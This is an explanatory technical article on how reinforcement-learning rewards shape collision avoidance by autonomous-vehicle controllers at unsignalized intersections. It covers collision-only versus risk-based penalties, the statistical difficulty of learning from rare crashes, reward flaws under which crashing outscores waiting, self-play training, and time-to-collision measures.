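# Proactive and reactive collision avoidance in learned controllers for autonomous vehicles at unsignalized intersections

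## Learned driving at intersections without traffic lights

At an unsignalized intersection, which has no traffic lights, drivers settle who goes first by rules, signs or negotiation. These intersections are among the harder places for an autonomous vehicle to drive. Researchers have trained controllers for them by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, to earn a higher numerical reward. How the controller drives depends heavily on how that reward is designed. A designer can penalize the controller only when it crashes, or can add a measure of danger that changes during the approach, well before any contact. Some researchers call the first design reactive and the second proactive, although both words also have an older meaning that describes how a car behaves on the road.

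Unsignalized intersections are the most common type in the United States, according to *About Intersection Safety*, a statistics page of the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). The page divides them into intersections with stop signs, with yield signs and with neither. Of the 42,514 people who died in US traffic in 2022, 12,036 died in crashes that involved an intersection. Of these, 4,204 died at intersections with signals and the other 7,832, about 65%, at intersections without them. The count includes driveway entrances. Since unsignalized intersections outnumber signalized ones, these figures do not show that any single unsignalized intersection is more dangerous than a signalized one.

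### What makes the crossing hard

FHWA's *Signalized Intersections* (2004) counts 32 points where vehicle paths meet at a crossing of two roads. Paths cross at 16 of these points, merge at eight and split at eight. A junction of three roads has nine such points. Traffic lights keep most crossing movements apart in time. Without lights, drivers have to do this themselves for every conflict zone, a patch of road that the paths of two vehicles share.

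California has explicit right-of-way rules for intersections without traffic lights, although *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) states that such intersections lack them. Under the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, the vehicle that arrives first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the right has priority. At a T-junction without signs, traffic on the through road has priority. But two drivers can disagree about who arrived first, or whether an oncoming car is "close enough to be dangerous" to someone turning left. The handbook also warns drivers never to assume that others will give way.

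*Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) builds this dependence on the observer into its definitions. It defines a space-sharing conflict as a situation from which one can reasonably infer that two road users intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. This is broader than the usual meaning of "conflict" in road safety, which is an encounter without contact that comes closer to a collision than a stated threshold. Each road user knows only part of what the other sees and intends, so one may perceive a conflict when the other doesn't. Road users resolve these conflicts largely by how they move. A driver who speeds up signals an intention to go first, and one who slows down early signals an intention to let the other go. The acceleration of the ego vehicle, the one that the learned controller drives, therefore changes what other drivers do next,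 and a forecast that treats their motion as fixed can be wrong for this reason alone.

*Autonomous Driving at Unsignalized Intersections* (Al-Sharman, Edes and colleagues, 2023), a survey of learned decision-making for this task, lists occlusion, which can hide relevant traffic, as a source of uncertainty along with sensor noise and the unknown intentions of other drivers. Human drivers creep forward once they reach the stop line to read those intentions better, and one left-turn planner in the survey imitates this.

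The simulated driver in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) assumes that other drivers follow the rules. Without this assumption, it would give equal weight to every physically possible movement of another car and keep making unnecessary evasive moves. It drops the assumption for a particular car once that car breaks the rules, for instance by failing to yield at an intersection.

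A power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed how hesitation at intersections can disrupt traffic. California drivers must treat a dead traffic light as an all-way stop, and Waymo's driverless taxis do the same. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark signals that day, but that they sometimes requested a confirmation check first, and a spike in these requests created a backlog. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that taxis froze and caused traffic jams.

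### A worked example

Suppose the ego vehicle is 20 m from a conflict zone that is 6 m long, and drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h). A second car on the crossing road is 30 m from the same zone and approaches at 12 m/s. Both cars are 5 m long, and their distances to the zone are measured from the front bumper.

At constant speed, the ego car enters the zone after 2.0 s. Its rear leaves the zone once its front has covered 20 + 6 + 5 = 31 m, which takes 3.1 s. The crossing car enters after 30/12 = 2.5 s and leaves after 41/12 ≈ 3.4 s. Both cars are in the zone between 2.5 s and 3.1 s, which for simplicity counts as a collision.

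The ego can avoid the collision by braking or accelerating. If it brakes immediately at a steady 2.5 m/s², it stops at the edge of the zone and the other car goes first. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it clears the zone just before the other car arrives. Under the Californian rule, the ego has priority because it reaches the junction half a second earlier, but the other driver may disagree. If that driver also accelerates at 2 m/s², the cars still collide, after 2.1 s instead of 2.5 s.

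### Reinforcement learning, by way of the intersection

A designer could write rules for such cases by hand, such as requiring a minimum time to collision (TTC), the time until two vehicles touch if both keep their current motion. Al-Sharman and colleagues consider this tedious because the designer has to tune many rules to cover the possible crossings. Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written rules with a learned policy, which maps the controller's observations to actions.

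At each step, the controller (the agent) receives a description of the situation (the state), takes an action, and gets back a number (the reward) and the next state. Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, use a nearly minimal version of the intersection task. Their state is 20 numbers giving the position and velocity of the ego and four other cars. Every car drives straight on, so the ego never has to steer and only chooses one of nine accelerations from −4 to 4 m/s² every 0.25 s. An episode (one complete attempt) ends when the ego is more than 30 m past the centre of the intersection, when it comes within half a metre of another car, or after 20 s.

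The reward in this set-up is never positive. At each step the ego loses points for deviating from a desired speed of 5 m/s, up to 6 points when it stands still. It also loses 100/(d² + 0.01) points for each other car, where d is the distance to that car in metres. This is about 1 point at 10 m and 25 points at 2 m. Standing still for one step is therefore penalized as much as passing one car at roughly 4 m. By choosing these numbers, the designer sets how the agent trades time against clearance.

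An agent that looked only at the next reward would drive straight into the collision in the worked example, since at first nothing bad happens. What it has to maximize is the discounted sum of all rewards to come:

V(s) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here the value function V gives the worth of state s if the agent follows its policy from there on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Xie and Liu use 0.99. With their time step of 0.25 s, the collision in the worked example is ten steps ahead, so a 100-point penalty for it counts as 100 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 points, in the first decision. With γ = 0.9, it would count as only about 35.

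To compare actions the agent needs a slightly different quantity, the action value Q(s, a), which is the discounted sum it obtains if it takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. It satisfies a recursion:

Q(s, a) = r + γQ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the policy takes there. Through this recursion a crash can influence decisions that come long before it. The low value of the last state before impact lowers the value of the state before that one, and so on backwards, until holding speed at 20 m has a lower value than braking at 20 m. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates Q for every available action, and the policy simply takes the action with the highest estimate. Actor-critic methods use two networks, an actor for the policy and a critic that estimates how good the actor's choices are.

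These estimates can be wrong, and then the car crashes when it could have avoided a collision. Xie and Liu tested four learning methods on 20,000 simulated crossings each. DQN collided in 79 crossings and the best method in one. Instead of estimating, the best method simulates each candidate action to the end in an exact model of the traffic, which no real car has. An optimizer with full knowledge of the traffic found a collision-free solution for every starting position, so the crashes were failures of learning. Crashes also became more frequent as the traffic grew more complicated. DQN's collision rate rose from zero with one car on a conflicting path to 1.06% with four. Crashes were so rare that they hardly affected the average reward, and the methods ranked differently by reward than by safety.

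The exercise leaves out much of what makes the real task hard. The other four cars hold their speed whatever the ego vehicle does, so they do not interact with it under Markkula and colleagues' definition, which requires both parties to adapt. Nothing is hidden from the ego vehicle either, so the problem is a Markov decision process, in which the state contains everything that matters for what happens next. Hidden lanes or unknown intentions would make the process partially observable, and the agent would have to act on incomplete observations.

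Other researchers set up the task differently. In *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (Dong and Guo, 2025), the learned policy takes control of every car that comes within 30 m of the junction. The state includes waiting times, queue lengths and a grid showing which blocks of the intersection are occupied, and the acceleration can take any value between −3 and 3 m/s². The agents in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice* drive in CARLA, a driving simulator, among vehicles of random shape, speed and lateral position. Their final evaluation includes three junctions that did not appear in training.

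All of this work is done in simulators because training on real roads would be slow and dangerous. Each of Xie and Liu's DQN agents took 2.5 million steps to train, about 174 hours of driving, and learned from its own collisions.

### Two meanings of reactive and proactive

In work on reward design, the distinction between proactive and reactive collision avoidance concerns the training signal. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, find two general approaches to safety in driving rewards. In the direct approach, the agent receives a negative reward only when it crashes, which is a collision-only penalty. In the other, the designer estimates the risk of a collision during the drive and sets the reward accordingly. A risk penalty is a version of this in which the agent receives a negative reward at each step in proportion to measured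 or predicted danger. Dong and Guo call reliance on the crash signal "reactive-safety" and present their own reward, which includes a prediction of long-term collision risk, as proactive.

Traffic safety researchers also use "proactive" and "reactive" to describe behaviour. Waymo (2026) contrasts last-second reactive manoeuvres with proactive avoidance, in which a competent driver anticipates a risk and stays out of the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes avoiding entry into a conflict from responding once in one, but measures only the response. In 16 simulated conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and a model of an always-attentive human driver prevented 10. Every simulation began with the conflict already under way, so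 the results do not show how often either driver would have avoided entering the conflict.

In the worked example, a proactive ego vehicle starts braking gently 20 m from the zone. If it waits one second, it has 10 m left and must brake at 5 m/s² to stop short of the zone. If it waits 1.5 seconds, it must brake at 10 m/s², which is more than an ordinary car can manage.

The training signal alone does not determine whether an agent brakes early or late. An agent with a collision-only penalty can learn to slow down early, because the recursion for Q carries the crash penalty back to the first decision if the estimates are good enough. An agent with a risk penalty can still brake late. For example, a penalty that applies only when TTC falls below 1 s is a proactive training signal because it comes before the crash, but at constant speed the ego first incurs it 1.5 s into the approach, when it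 can no longer stop in time. If the penalty is also small compared with the reward for keeping speed, the agent may maximize its return by incurring the penalty and braking late, or not at all. One has to measure the car's behaviour to determine whether a given danger signal produces earlier braking.

### Where a danger signal can enter

The most direct way to use such a signal is to put it in the reward. In *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020) penalized risky situations instead of collisions alone. They report that the resulting policy drove more safely than a DQN with the conventional collision-based reward and was less overcautious than a hand-written rule. A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and add the danger measure to the observation, so that the policy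 can respond to it. Dong and Guo cite earlier work that added a predicted-collision term to the state.

Risk can also constrain learning. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) train critics to estimate danger, separate from the critic that estimates reward, and use the danger estimates to push the policy's actions into a region considered safe.

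The last option is an action filter, which checks each action the policy chooses and overrides it if necessary. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020) built one in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*. It takes over braking and steering when it detects an urgent threat, and its trigger depends on how risky the current driving policy is. A filter can be added without changing how the policy is trained. Xie and Liu recommend a short-horizon collision check for all four of their methods, because none was free of collisions.

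## Why a penalty given only at the collision teaches weak safety

The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues cites a dozen papers whose only safety reward is a fixed penalty for crashing. This penalty has four possible weaknesses. Crashes are rare, so the agent seldom receives it. It also arrives after the last moment when the car could have avoided the crash. Depending on the other rewards, crashing can score higher than waiting. A crossing that misses another car by centimetres scores the same as one with a wide margin. None of these weaknesses applies under all conditions, and some agents trained with such a penalty have learned to avoid nearly all crashes in simulation.

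### Rare crashes make the return noisy

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) express the argument from rarity mathematically in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. They consider complete attempts at a manoeuvre such as overtaking. Each attempt has a return R, the sum of its rewards. The attempt ends in a crash with probability p, in which case R is −r. Otherwise R lies between −1 and 1, depending on how smoothly and successfully the car drove.

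If a policy crashes with probability p and the penalty for a crash is r, crashes lower its expected return by pr. When pr is small compared with the other rewards, a policy that occasionally crashes but completes more manoeuvres scores higher than a careful one. The rest of the return can differ by at most 2 points between two policies, so the penalty is certain to outweigh any gain from riskier driving only if pr is about 2 or more. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore require r to be far larger than 1/p.

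This makes the return very noisy. Its variance is

Var(R) = E[R²] − (E[R])²

Crashes alone contribute pr² to the first term, and the mean cannot be further from zero than pr + (1 − p). It follows that

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

which is Lemma 3 of the paper. When p is small and r is at least 1/p, the variance is roughly pr².

Suppose a designer wants no more than one crash in 10,000 crossings, so p = 0.0001, and sets r = 100,000, ten times 1/p. Crashes then reduce the return by an average of 10 points per crossing. The variance is at least 1,000,000 − 121 = 999,879, so the standard deviation is about 1,000 points, while the mean is near −10. If the agent learns from batches of 1,000 crossings, about 90% of the batches contain no crash and have a mean return between −1 and 1. A batch with one crash has a mean of about −100. The designer needs about 120,000 crossings from each policy to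 distinguish this one from one that crashes twice as often, with a gap of two standard errors, because the learner in effect has to count crashes, which are rare. A somewhat smaller penalty would not help, because it shrinks the difference between the two policies along with the noise.

A common remedy for noisy returns is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the usual return, so that the agent learns only from the difference. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. They instead take safety out of the learned part and enforce it with fixed constraints.

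The lemma is about the return, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues infer from it that the gradient, the direction in which learning adjusts the policy, is even harder to estimate. The lemma matters mainly for policies that are already fairly safe, since an untrained agent crashes often and receives plenty of penalties. Xie and Liu's DQN still collided about once in 250 crossings after training, so a batch of 1,000 crossings would contain about four crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a crash probability of 10⁻⁹ as an example of a real safety target, and at that rate an agent would need a billion attempts on average to experience one crash.

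### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, extend the argument from crash penalties to deep learning in general. They divide the training data into normal events and rare critical ones, and assume that the normal events add noise to the gradient but contribute nothing to it on average. Dropping the normal events then leaves the gradient estimate unbiased. Under a further independence assumption, it also multiplies the variance by at most the share of critical events. If one event in a million is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million.

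The published version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024), describes the variance as growing exponentially with rarity because it defines rarity as a logarithm. The variance is inversely proportional to the share of critical events itself. Liu and Feng also point out that a safer vehicle produces fewer critical events, so each improvement makes the next one harder to learn.

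The assumption about normal events is strong for a driving policy, because ordinary crossings teach an agent to keep moving and drive smoothly. It better fits Liu and Feng's own application, testing, where a network controls the cars around the vehicle under test and learns to create dangerous situations for it. They report that dense deep reinforcement learning, which learns only from critical states, greatly reduced the variance in that task. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2024 paper on the same kind of testing, extended the method to learners that store values in a table instead of a network.

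The 2022 version's most useful point for reward design is that the set of critical events should include near misses as well as crashes, because the learner has to compare what failed with what worked. The set should also exclude the early part of a crash trajectory, before anything dangerous has happened. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) similarly calls learning from crashes alone statistically inefficient for crash prediction. It proposes adding near misses to the data, which lowers the variance of the estimates without requiring more crashes.

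Another response is to produce more critical events. In *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024), Yang, Li and colleagues train the surrounding vehicles to cause near misses and adjust the difficulty as the driving agent improves. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) explains that this adjustment matters because, if the surrounding traffic is too aggressive, the agent no longer gets a useful gradient and becomes overly conservative instead of learning to avoid accidents.

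### The penalty comes after the last chance to brake

In the worked example, the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s and starts 20 m from the conflict zone. If it does nothing, it collides after 2.5 s. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 m to stop, so it has to start braking within 13.75 m, or 1.375 s. It can also avoid the collision by accelerating at 2 m/s², but only if it starts within the first 0.05 s. With these two options, the point of no return is at 1.375 s, and the penalty comes 1.125 s later. An agent that decides every 0.1 s makes its last useful decision at 1.3 s, and its next eleven decisions cannot prevent the collision.

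The agent has to learn which of its decisions mattered. The basic policy-gradient method described by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues multiplies the return of the whole attempt by a sum over all the actions in it. A crash therefore makes every action in that attempt less likely, including sensible ones and ones that made no difference. These errors cancel out only over many attempts, and the noise grows with the number of steps. In their example, a merging manoeuvre with ten decisions per second, an attempt lasts about 250 steps.

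A learner that estimates Q passes the penalty back through the recursion, discounting it at each step. How much of it reaches the decisions that can still prevent the crash depends on the discount factor and the time between decisions. The table shows how much of a 100-point crash penalty remains in the worked example. The first number in each cell is for the first decision, and the second is for the last decision at which hard braking can still avoid the crash.

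| Time between decisions | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 90 / 95 | 60 / 77 | 35 / 59 |
| 0.1 s | 78 / 89 | 28 / 54 | 7 / 28 |
| 1/30 s | 47 / 71 | 2 / 17 | 0.04 / 3 |

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) collected the settings of ten driving studies. Eight used a discount factor of 0.99, though one of these values was a guess by the study's first author. Time steps ranged from 33 ms to 2 s. In most of these studies, discounting alone would have reduced the collision penalty only a little.

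Even a heavily discounted penalty works if nothing else is at stake, since an agent avoids a loss of 7 points as readily as a loss of 78. It fails when the agent gives up other rewards by braking. One of the ten studies, a system called CIRL, used γ = 0.9 with steps of 0.1 s. At each step it rewarded the agent with its speed in km/h, and it deducted 100 points for hitting a vehicle. Leaving out its other terms, this reward can be applied to the worked example:

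- If the ego holds 36 km/h until it crashes, it collects 334 points of discounted speed reward and loses 7 for the crash, for a total of 327.
- If it brakes gently to a stop at the edge of the zone, accelerates again at the same rate and drives on, it collects 281.

The crash scores higher. With γ = 0.99, the crash scores 722 and stopping scores 2,624, so the agent should stop.

In principle, a late penalty does no harm if the value function's estimates are accurate and the discount factor suits the time step, because the value function already accounts for future penalties. But to make accurate estimates near the point where a collision becomes unavoidable, the controller needs experience of crashes that began there, and a fairly safe policy produces few of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the recursion behind the value function assumes a Markov decision process, which traffic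 with unpredictable drivers may not be.

A fixed penalty also gives the agent no reason to brake once the crash is unavoidable. Some designers therefore make the penalty depend on speed. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) multiplies the penalty by 1 + 0.1v, where v is the speed in m/s. If the ego in the worked example starts braking hard at 1.5 s, slightly too late, it has slowed to 2 m/s when it collides, so its penalty is multiplied by 1.2 instead of the 2 that applies at 10 m/s.

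### When crashing scores higher than waiting

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human driver would wait, but the agent may drive into the obstacle because the penalty for lack of progress grows while it waits and can exceed the penalty for a collision.

A reward that Jianyu Chen and colleagues designed for a roundabout in 2019, one of the ten in Knox and colleagues' collection, soon penalized waiting as heavily as crashing. It deducted 0.1 points every 0.1 s, to encourage the agent to hurry, and 10 points for a collision, so standing still for 10 s lost as many points as a crash. A crash also ended the episode, which stopped the deductions. With the discounting used in that study, the break-even point is slightly later, at about 11 s, still well within the 50 s time limit.

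Raising the collision penalty can fix this. If the agent is penalized c points per decision while it waits, the total discounted penalty for waiting forever is c/(1 − γ). Chen's agent made a decision every 0.4 s and was penalized 0.4 points each time, with γ = 0.99, so the total penalty for waiting could not exceed 40 points. A collision penalty above 40 would therefore have made hitting the obstacle worse than waiting. Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) accept that different weights may mitigate the problem, but object that the agent still learns nothing about the risk of the actions that lead up to a collision. They also stopped penalizing timeouts, because a car at an intersection sometimes has to wait a long time.

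Knox and colleagues tested how common such flaws were in the rewards of the time. For nine of the ten studies, they could compare the scores of a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher score. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where the standards of real roads don't apply. Another came from the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator. That reward gave one point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for complete collision damage. A car that crashed after 500 m scored 501 points, while a parked car scored zero.

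For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. One of them was for intersections with blocked views. It deducted 0.01 points per 0.2 s step and 10 points for a crash, and gave 1 point for reaching the other side. By their estimate a successful crossing scores 0.8, a crash halfway −10.1, and standing still until the 20 s limit −1. If p is now the probability of success, the two options are equal when

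−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.835. Under this reward, driving scores higher than standing still as long as the car crashes in fewer than about one crossing in six.

One crash in six crossings works out to one crash per 0.11 km. The other reward, the strictest of the nine, broke even at one crash per 1.02 km. That rate is still about 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. Distance is a harsh measure for these tasks, because each attempt covers only 20 to 40 m, all of it difficult driving, but one crash in six crossings is unacceptable by any measure.

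These rewards are from 2017 to 2020, but the same arithmetic applies to two newer ones. In both, a crash that ends the trip scores less than not moving, but an agent can crash on more than half its trips before driving scores worse than not moving. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and deducts 0.75 for a collision, so if a crash ends the trip, driving breaks even at a crash rate of 57%. In the paper's simulator the trip continues after a collision, so an agent that hits another car and then reaches its goal scores 0.25, more than one that never moves. Sisask and colleagues give 0.25 points for each of up to eight waypoints and, in their evaluation settings, deduct 2 points for a collision at 10 m/s. Ignoring some small terms, a crash halfway scores −1, so driving breaks even when two in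 three trips end in such a crash.

Even so, the agents of Cornelisse and colleagues collided in only 0.44% of cases in 10,000 scenes held out from training. The tests evaluate the reward, which is only one influence on what an agent does. All nine older rewards and both newer ones score a successful trip above a crash, so the best policy still always arrives safely. The flaw matters when the agent has to choose between moving at some risk and waiting, as it often does at an unsignalized intersection.

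Designers can now check for this kind of flaw before training. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents the reward as an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and verifies it together with a model of the vehicle. One query checks whether other rewards can compensate for a loss of safety reward. If a check fails, the software returns a counterexample that shows where the problem is.

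### How far a larger penalty helps

If the designer makes the penalty very large, the agent may learn not to move at all, because early in training it crashes often however it drives, and standing still is then its best option. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

During training, Sisask and colleagues scaled each simulated driver's collision penalty by a random coefficient between 0 and 1. Pairs in which at least one driver had a coefficient below 0.1 accounted for 49% of collisions, though they would make up only about 19% of random pairs. When one driver had a low coefficient, the other driver's made little difference, perhaps because one careful driver can't prevent every collision. The penalty for leaving the road had a similar coefficient. Cars with very low values left the road more often, but raising the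 value above 0.25 made no further difference.

A larger penalty can therefore remove the incentive to hit an obstacle by making waiting score higher than crashing. But it does not make crashes more frequent in the training data, and by Lemma 3 the variance grows with the square of the penalty.

### A narrow miss scores the same as a safe crossing

Suppose the ego in the worked example accelerates immediately at 2 m/s². Its rear leaves the conflict zone after 2.483 s, when the other car is 20 cm from the zone and will reach it at 2.5 s. If the ego brakes instead, the other car leaves the conflict zone more than half a second before the ego reaches it. A collision-only penalty is zero in both cases, and any reward for saving time favours accelerating. Abouelazm and colleagues make the same criticism of this kind of reward in their 2024 review.

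Here too, a value function can partly compensate. If one in a hundred such narrow passes ends in a crash because the other driver speeds up, each has an expected penalty of r/100, and an agent with enough experience will learn to avoid them. But it has to learn this from the crashes, so it needs several hundred narrow passes to get a reasonable estimate. It also needs a simulator in which other drivers sometimes speed up. In a simulation like Xie and Liu's, where they never do, a collision-only penalty would give the agent no reason to widen a margin of 17 ms.

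Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters in which two cars were on course to collide, one on a main road and the other on a side road behind a stop line. The same policy, trained with a penalty for contact but none for risk, drove both cars. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of encounters, although it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter.

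A true collision rate of up to about 5% could still produce zero collisions in 63 encounters. The two cars also shared a policy, so each met a driver that behaved like itself, whereas a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait. When the policy drove among other traffic in CARLA, two of its 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it did not yield at a four-way stop. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 stop-sign violations and found that in 14% of them the car drove on and created a dangerous situation. A penalty for risk would not necessarily have taught the policy the right of way, since the risk can be equally low whichever car goes first.

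### Whether simulators can supply enough crashes

Another reply to the argument from rarity is to simulate far more driving, since a simulated crash harms no one. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this reply. In self-play, copies of the same policy drive all the cars and learn together. The paper's system, Gigaflow, simulates 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors, and trained a policy on 1.6 billion km of driving. According to Sisask and colleagues, who modelled their own reward on Gigaflow's, the policy drove more than 3 million simulated km between incidents, counting both collisions and departures from the road.

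At a rate of one incident per 3.2 million km, 1.6 billion km of driving would contain only about 500 incidents. But Cornelisse and colleagues describe how self-play agents crash often early in training, so the agents get most of their experience of crashes while they still drive badly. Gigaflow shows that a policy can become very safe in simulation without a separate measure of risk, but only with an enormous amount of driving.

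With less training, collision rates are further from those of human drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues trained their agents for 2 billion steps, which took a day on one graphics processor. Each scene lasts 9 s, so if the agents averaged 10 m/s, their collision rate of 0.44% is about one collision per 20 km. The paper cites human rates of one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco and one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States. The comparison is rough because the simulator counts every contact, however light.

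More varied training reduces collisions, but with diminishing returns. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports how often agents caused a collision when driving among simulated cars that follow a standard driving model. The rate was 42.8% after self-play on 10 maps, 5.8% with 1,000 maps and 3.2% with 10,000. With 50,000 maps it was 3.8%, a difference within the margin of error. The rate of all collisions, including those the agent did not cause, still fell slightly, from 9.0% to 7.6%.

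Simulation on this scale also depends on simple inputs. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) wanted a policy that drives from camera images. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, they agree that self-play produces many dangerous encounters that are very rare in recordings of human driving. But large image-based networks are slow to run and train, and reinforcement learning needs billions of steps, so they considered direct training to require too much computation. They first trained a small network by reinforcement learning on exact positions and speeds, then trained the image-based network to imitate it.

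A simulator can only produce crashes that its model of traffic allows. Sisask and colleagues gave their agents exact positions and speeds for the nearest 63 objects within 100 m, even those behind a wall, so a hidden car never caused a crash in training. They want to use their policy on real roads in Tartu, Estonia, and write that they must first add occlusion and detection errors to the simulation.

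## Measuring how close two vehicles are to a collision

To signal danger before a crash, a designer needs a threat measure, a number for how close a situation is to a collision. Most of these measures come from traffic engineers, who call them surrogate safety measures. Developers of autonomous vehicles often call them criticality metrics. Crashes at any one junction are too rare to study, so engineers also count near misses. In *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues review 43 measures and credit General Motors with popularizing the practice of counting near misses in 1968.

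Most of the measures forecast how both vehicles will move, usually by assuming constant speed, and then summarize the forecast in one number. Their results can differ because they use different forecasts or because they measure different features of the same forecast.

The calculations below also assume that each car in the worked example is 2 m wide and that both drive straight through the middle of a conflict zone that is 6 m square. So far, a collision has meant that both cars are in the zone, which happens after 2.5 s. The car bodies touch later, after 2.67 s.

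### Time to collision

For a car that follows another in the same lane, TTC is the gap between them divided by the speed at which it closes:

TTC = (s − l) / (v₁ − v₂)

Here s is the distance between the two front bumpers in metres, l is the length of the front car in metres, v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars in m/s, and TTC is in seconds. A car driving at 10 m/s, 12 m behind the rear bumper of a car driving at 6 m/s, has a TTC of 3 s. If the rear car is not faster than the front car, TTC is infinite.

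This formula cannot handle crossing paths. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (Li, Anis and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition that can, in which TTC is the earliest future time at which the predicted shapes of the two vehicles overlap. The value then depends on the shape the designer chooses.

The simplest choice is to treat each vehicle as a point, but this works badly at intersections. Westhofen and colleagues explain that two paths may well cross there, but two points will hardly ever be at the crossing at exactly the same time. In the worked example, the cars' centres never come closer than 3.1 m, so the TTC between them is infinite even though the cars collide.

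A second method, used in *Exploring the impact of traffic signal control and connected and automated vehicles* (2024), counts a crossing conflict when the first car to enter the conflict zone will still be there when the second arrives. TTC is the second car's distance to the zone divided by its speed, which is 30/12 = 2.5 s in the worked example.

A third method draws a circle around each vehicle. Let **p** be the position of the other car's centre relative to the ego's, **w** its relative velocity, and D the sum of the two radii. At constant velocity the circles touch when the distance between the centres equals D:

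|**p** + **w**t|² = D²

Multiplied out, this is a quadratic equation in t:

(**w**·**w**)t² + 2(**p**·**w**)t + (**p**·**p** − D²) = 0

If the circles do not overlap yet, TTC is the smaller positive solution. If the equation has no real solution, the circles never touch.

The smallest circle around a car 5 m long and 2 m wide has a radius of 2.69 m, so D is 5.39 m. At the start of the worked example, the other car's centre is 25.5 m ahead of the ego's and 35.5 m to the side. The equation becomes

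244t² − 1,362t + 1,881.5 = 0

and its smaller solution is 2.51 s. The circles touch 0.16 s before the cars do because they include empty space beside the doors. At a crossing this adds a small safety margin, but on an ordinary road it causes false alarms. Two cars that pass in opposite directions, with their centres 3.5 m apart, never touch, yet their circles overlap. Abouelazm and colleagues use enclosing circles at intersections, where they want extra clearance to the side, and the vehicles' length and width elsewhere.

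Representing vehicles as rectangles is more accurate but requires knowing each vehicle's heading. In *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025) calculate when two rectangles would meet lengthwise and when they would meet sideways, check that they also overlap in the other direction at that moment, and take the earlier time. An existing version assumed that both vehicles point the same way, which is rarely true at an intersection. The new version rotates one vehicle into the other's frame of reference and treats a truck and its trailer as separate rectangles. In 30 simulated cut-ins by trucks with trailers, it identified 14 of 15 sideswipe collisions, while the existing version identified seven.

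Li and colleagues compared the one-dimensional lane formula with a three-dimensional calculation in simulation. The lane formula could be off by about 20% when TTC was below 1.5 s, and by 300% when it was higher. The larger error matters for early warnings, since the worked example starts with a TTC of 2.5 s, which is above 1.5 s.

Some papers use the term TTC for a different quantity. In *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (2017), the simple policy used for comparison waits until the "TTC", defined as the time until another car reaches an imaginary line extending from the ego vehicle, exceeds a threshold. This time is finite for every approaching car, whether or not a collision is likely.

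### A near miss with an infinite TTC

Suppose the crossing car starts 40 m from the conflict zone instead of 30 m. At constant speed, it enters after 40/12 = 3.33 s, but the ego's rear has already left at 3.1 s. The cars do not touch, so TTC based on their outlines is infinite, as it would be on an empty road.

Post-encroachment time (PET) does register this near miss. It is the time between one vehicle leaving the conflict zone and the next entering:

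PET = t(second car enters) − t(first car leaves)

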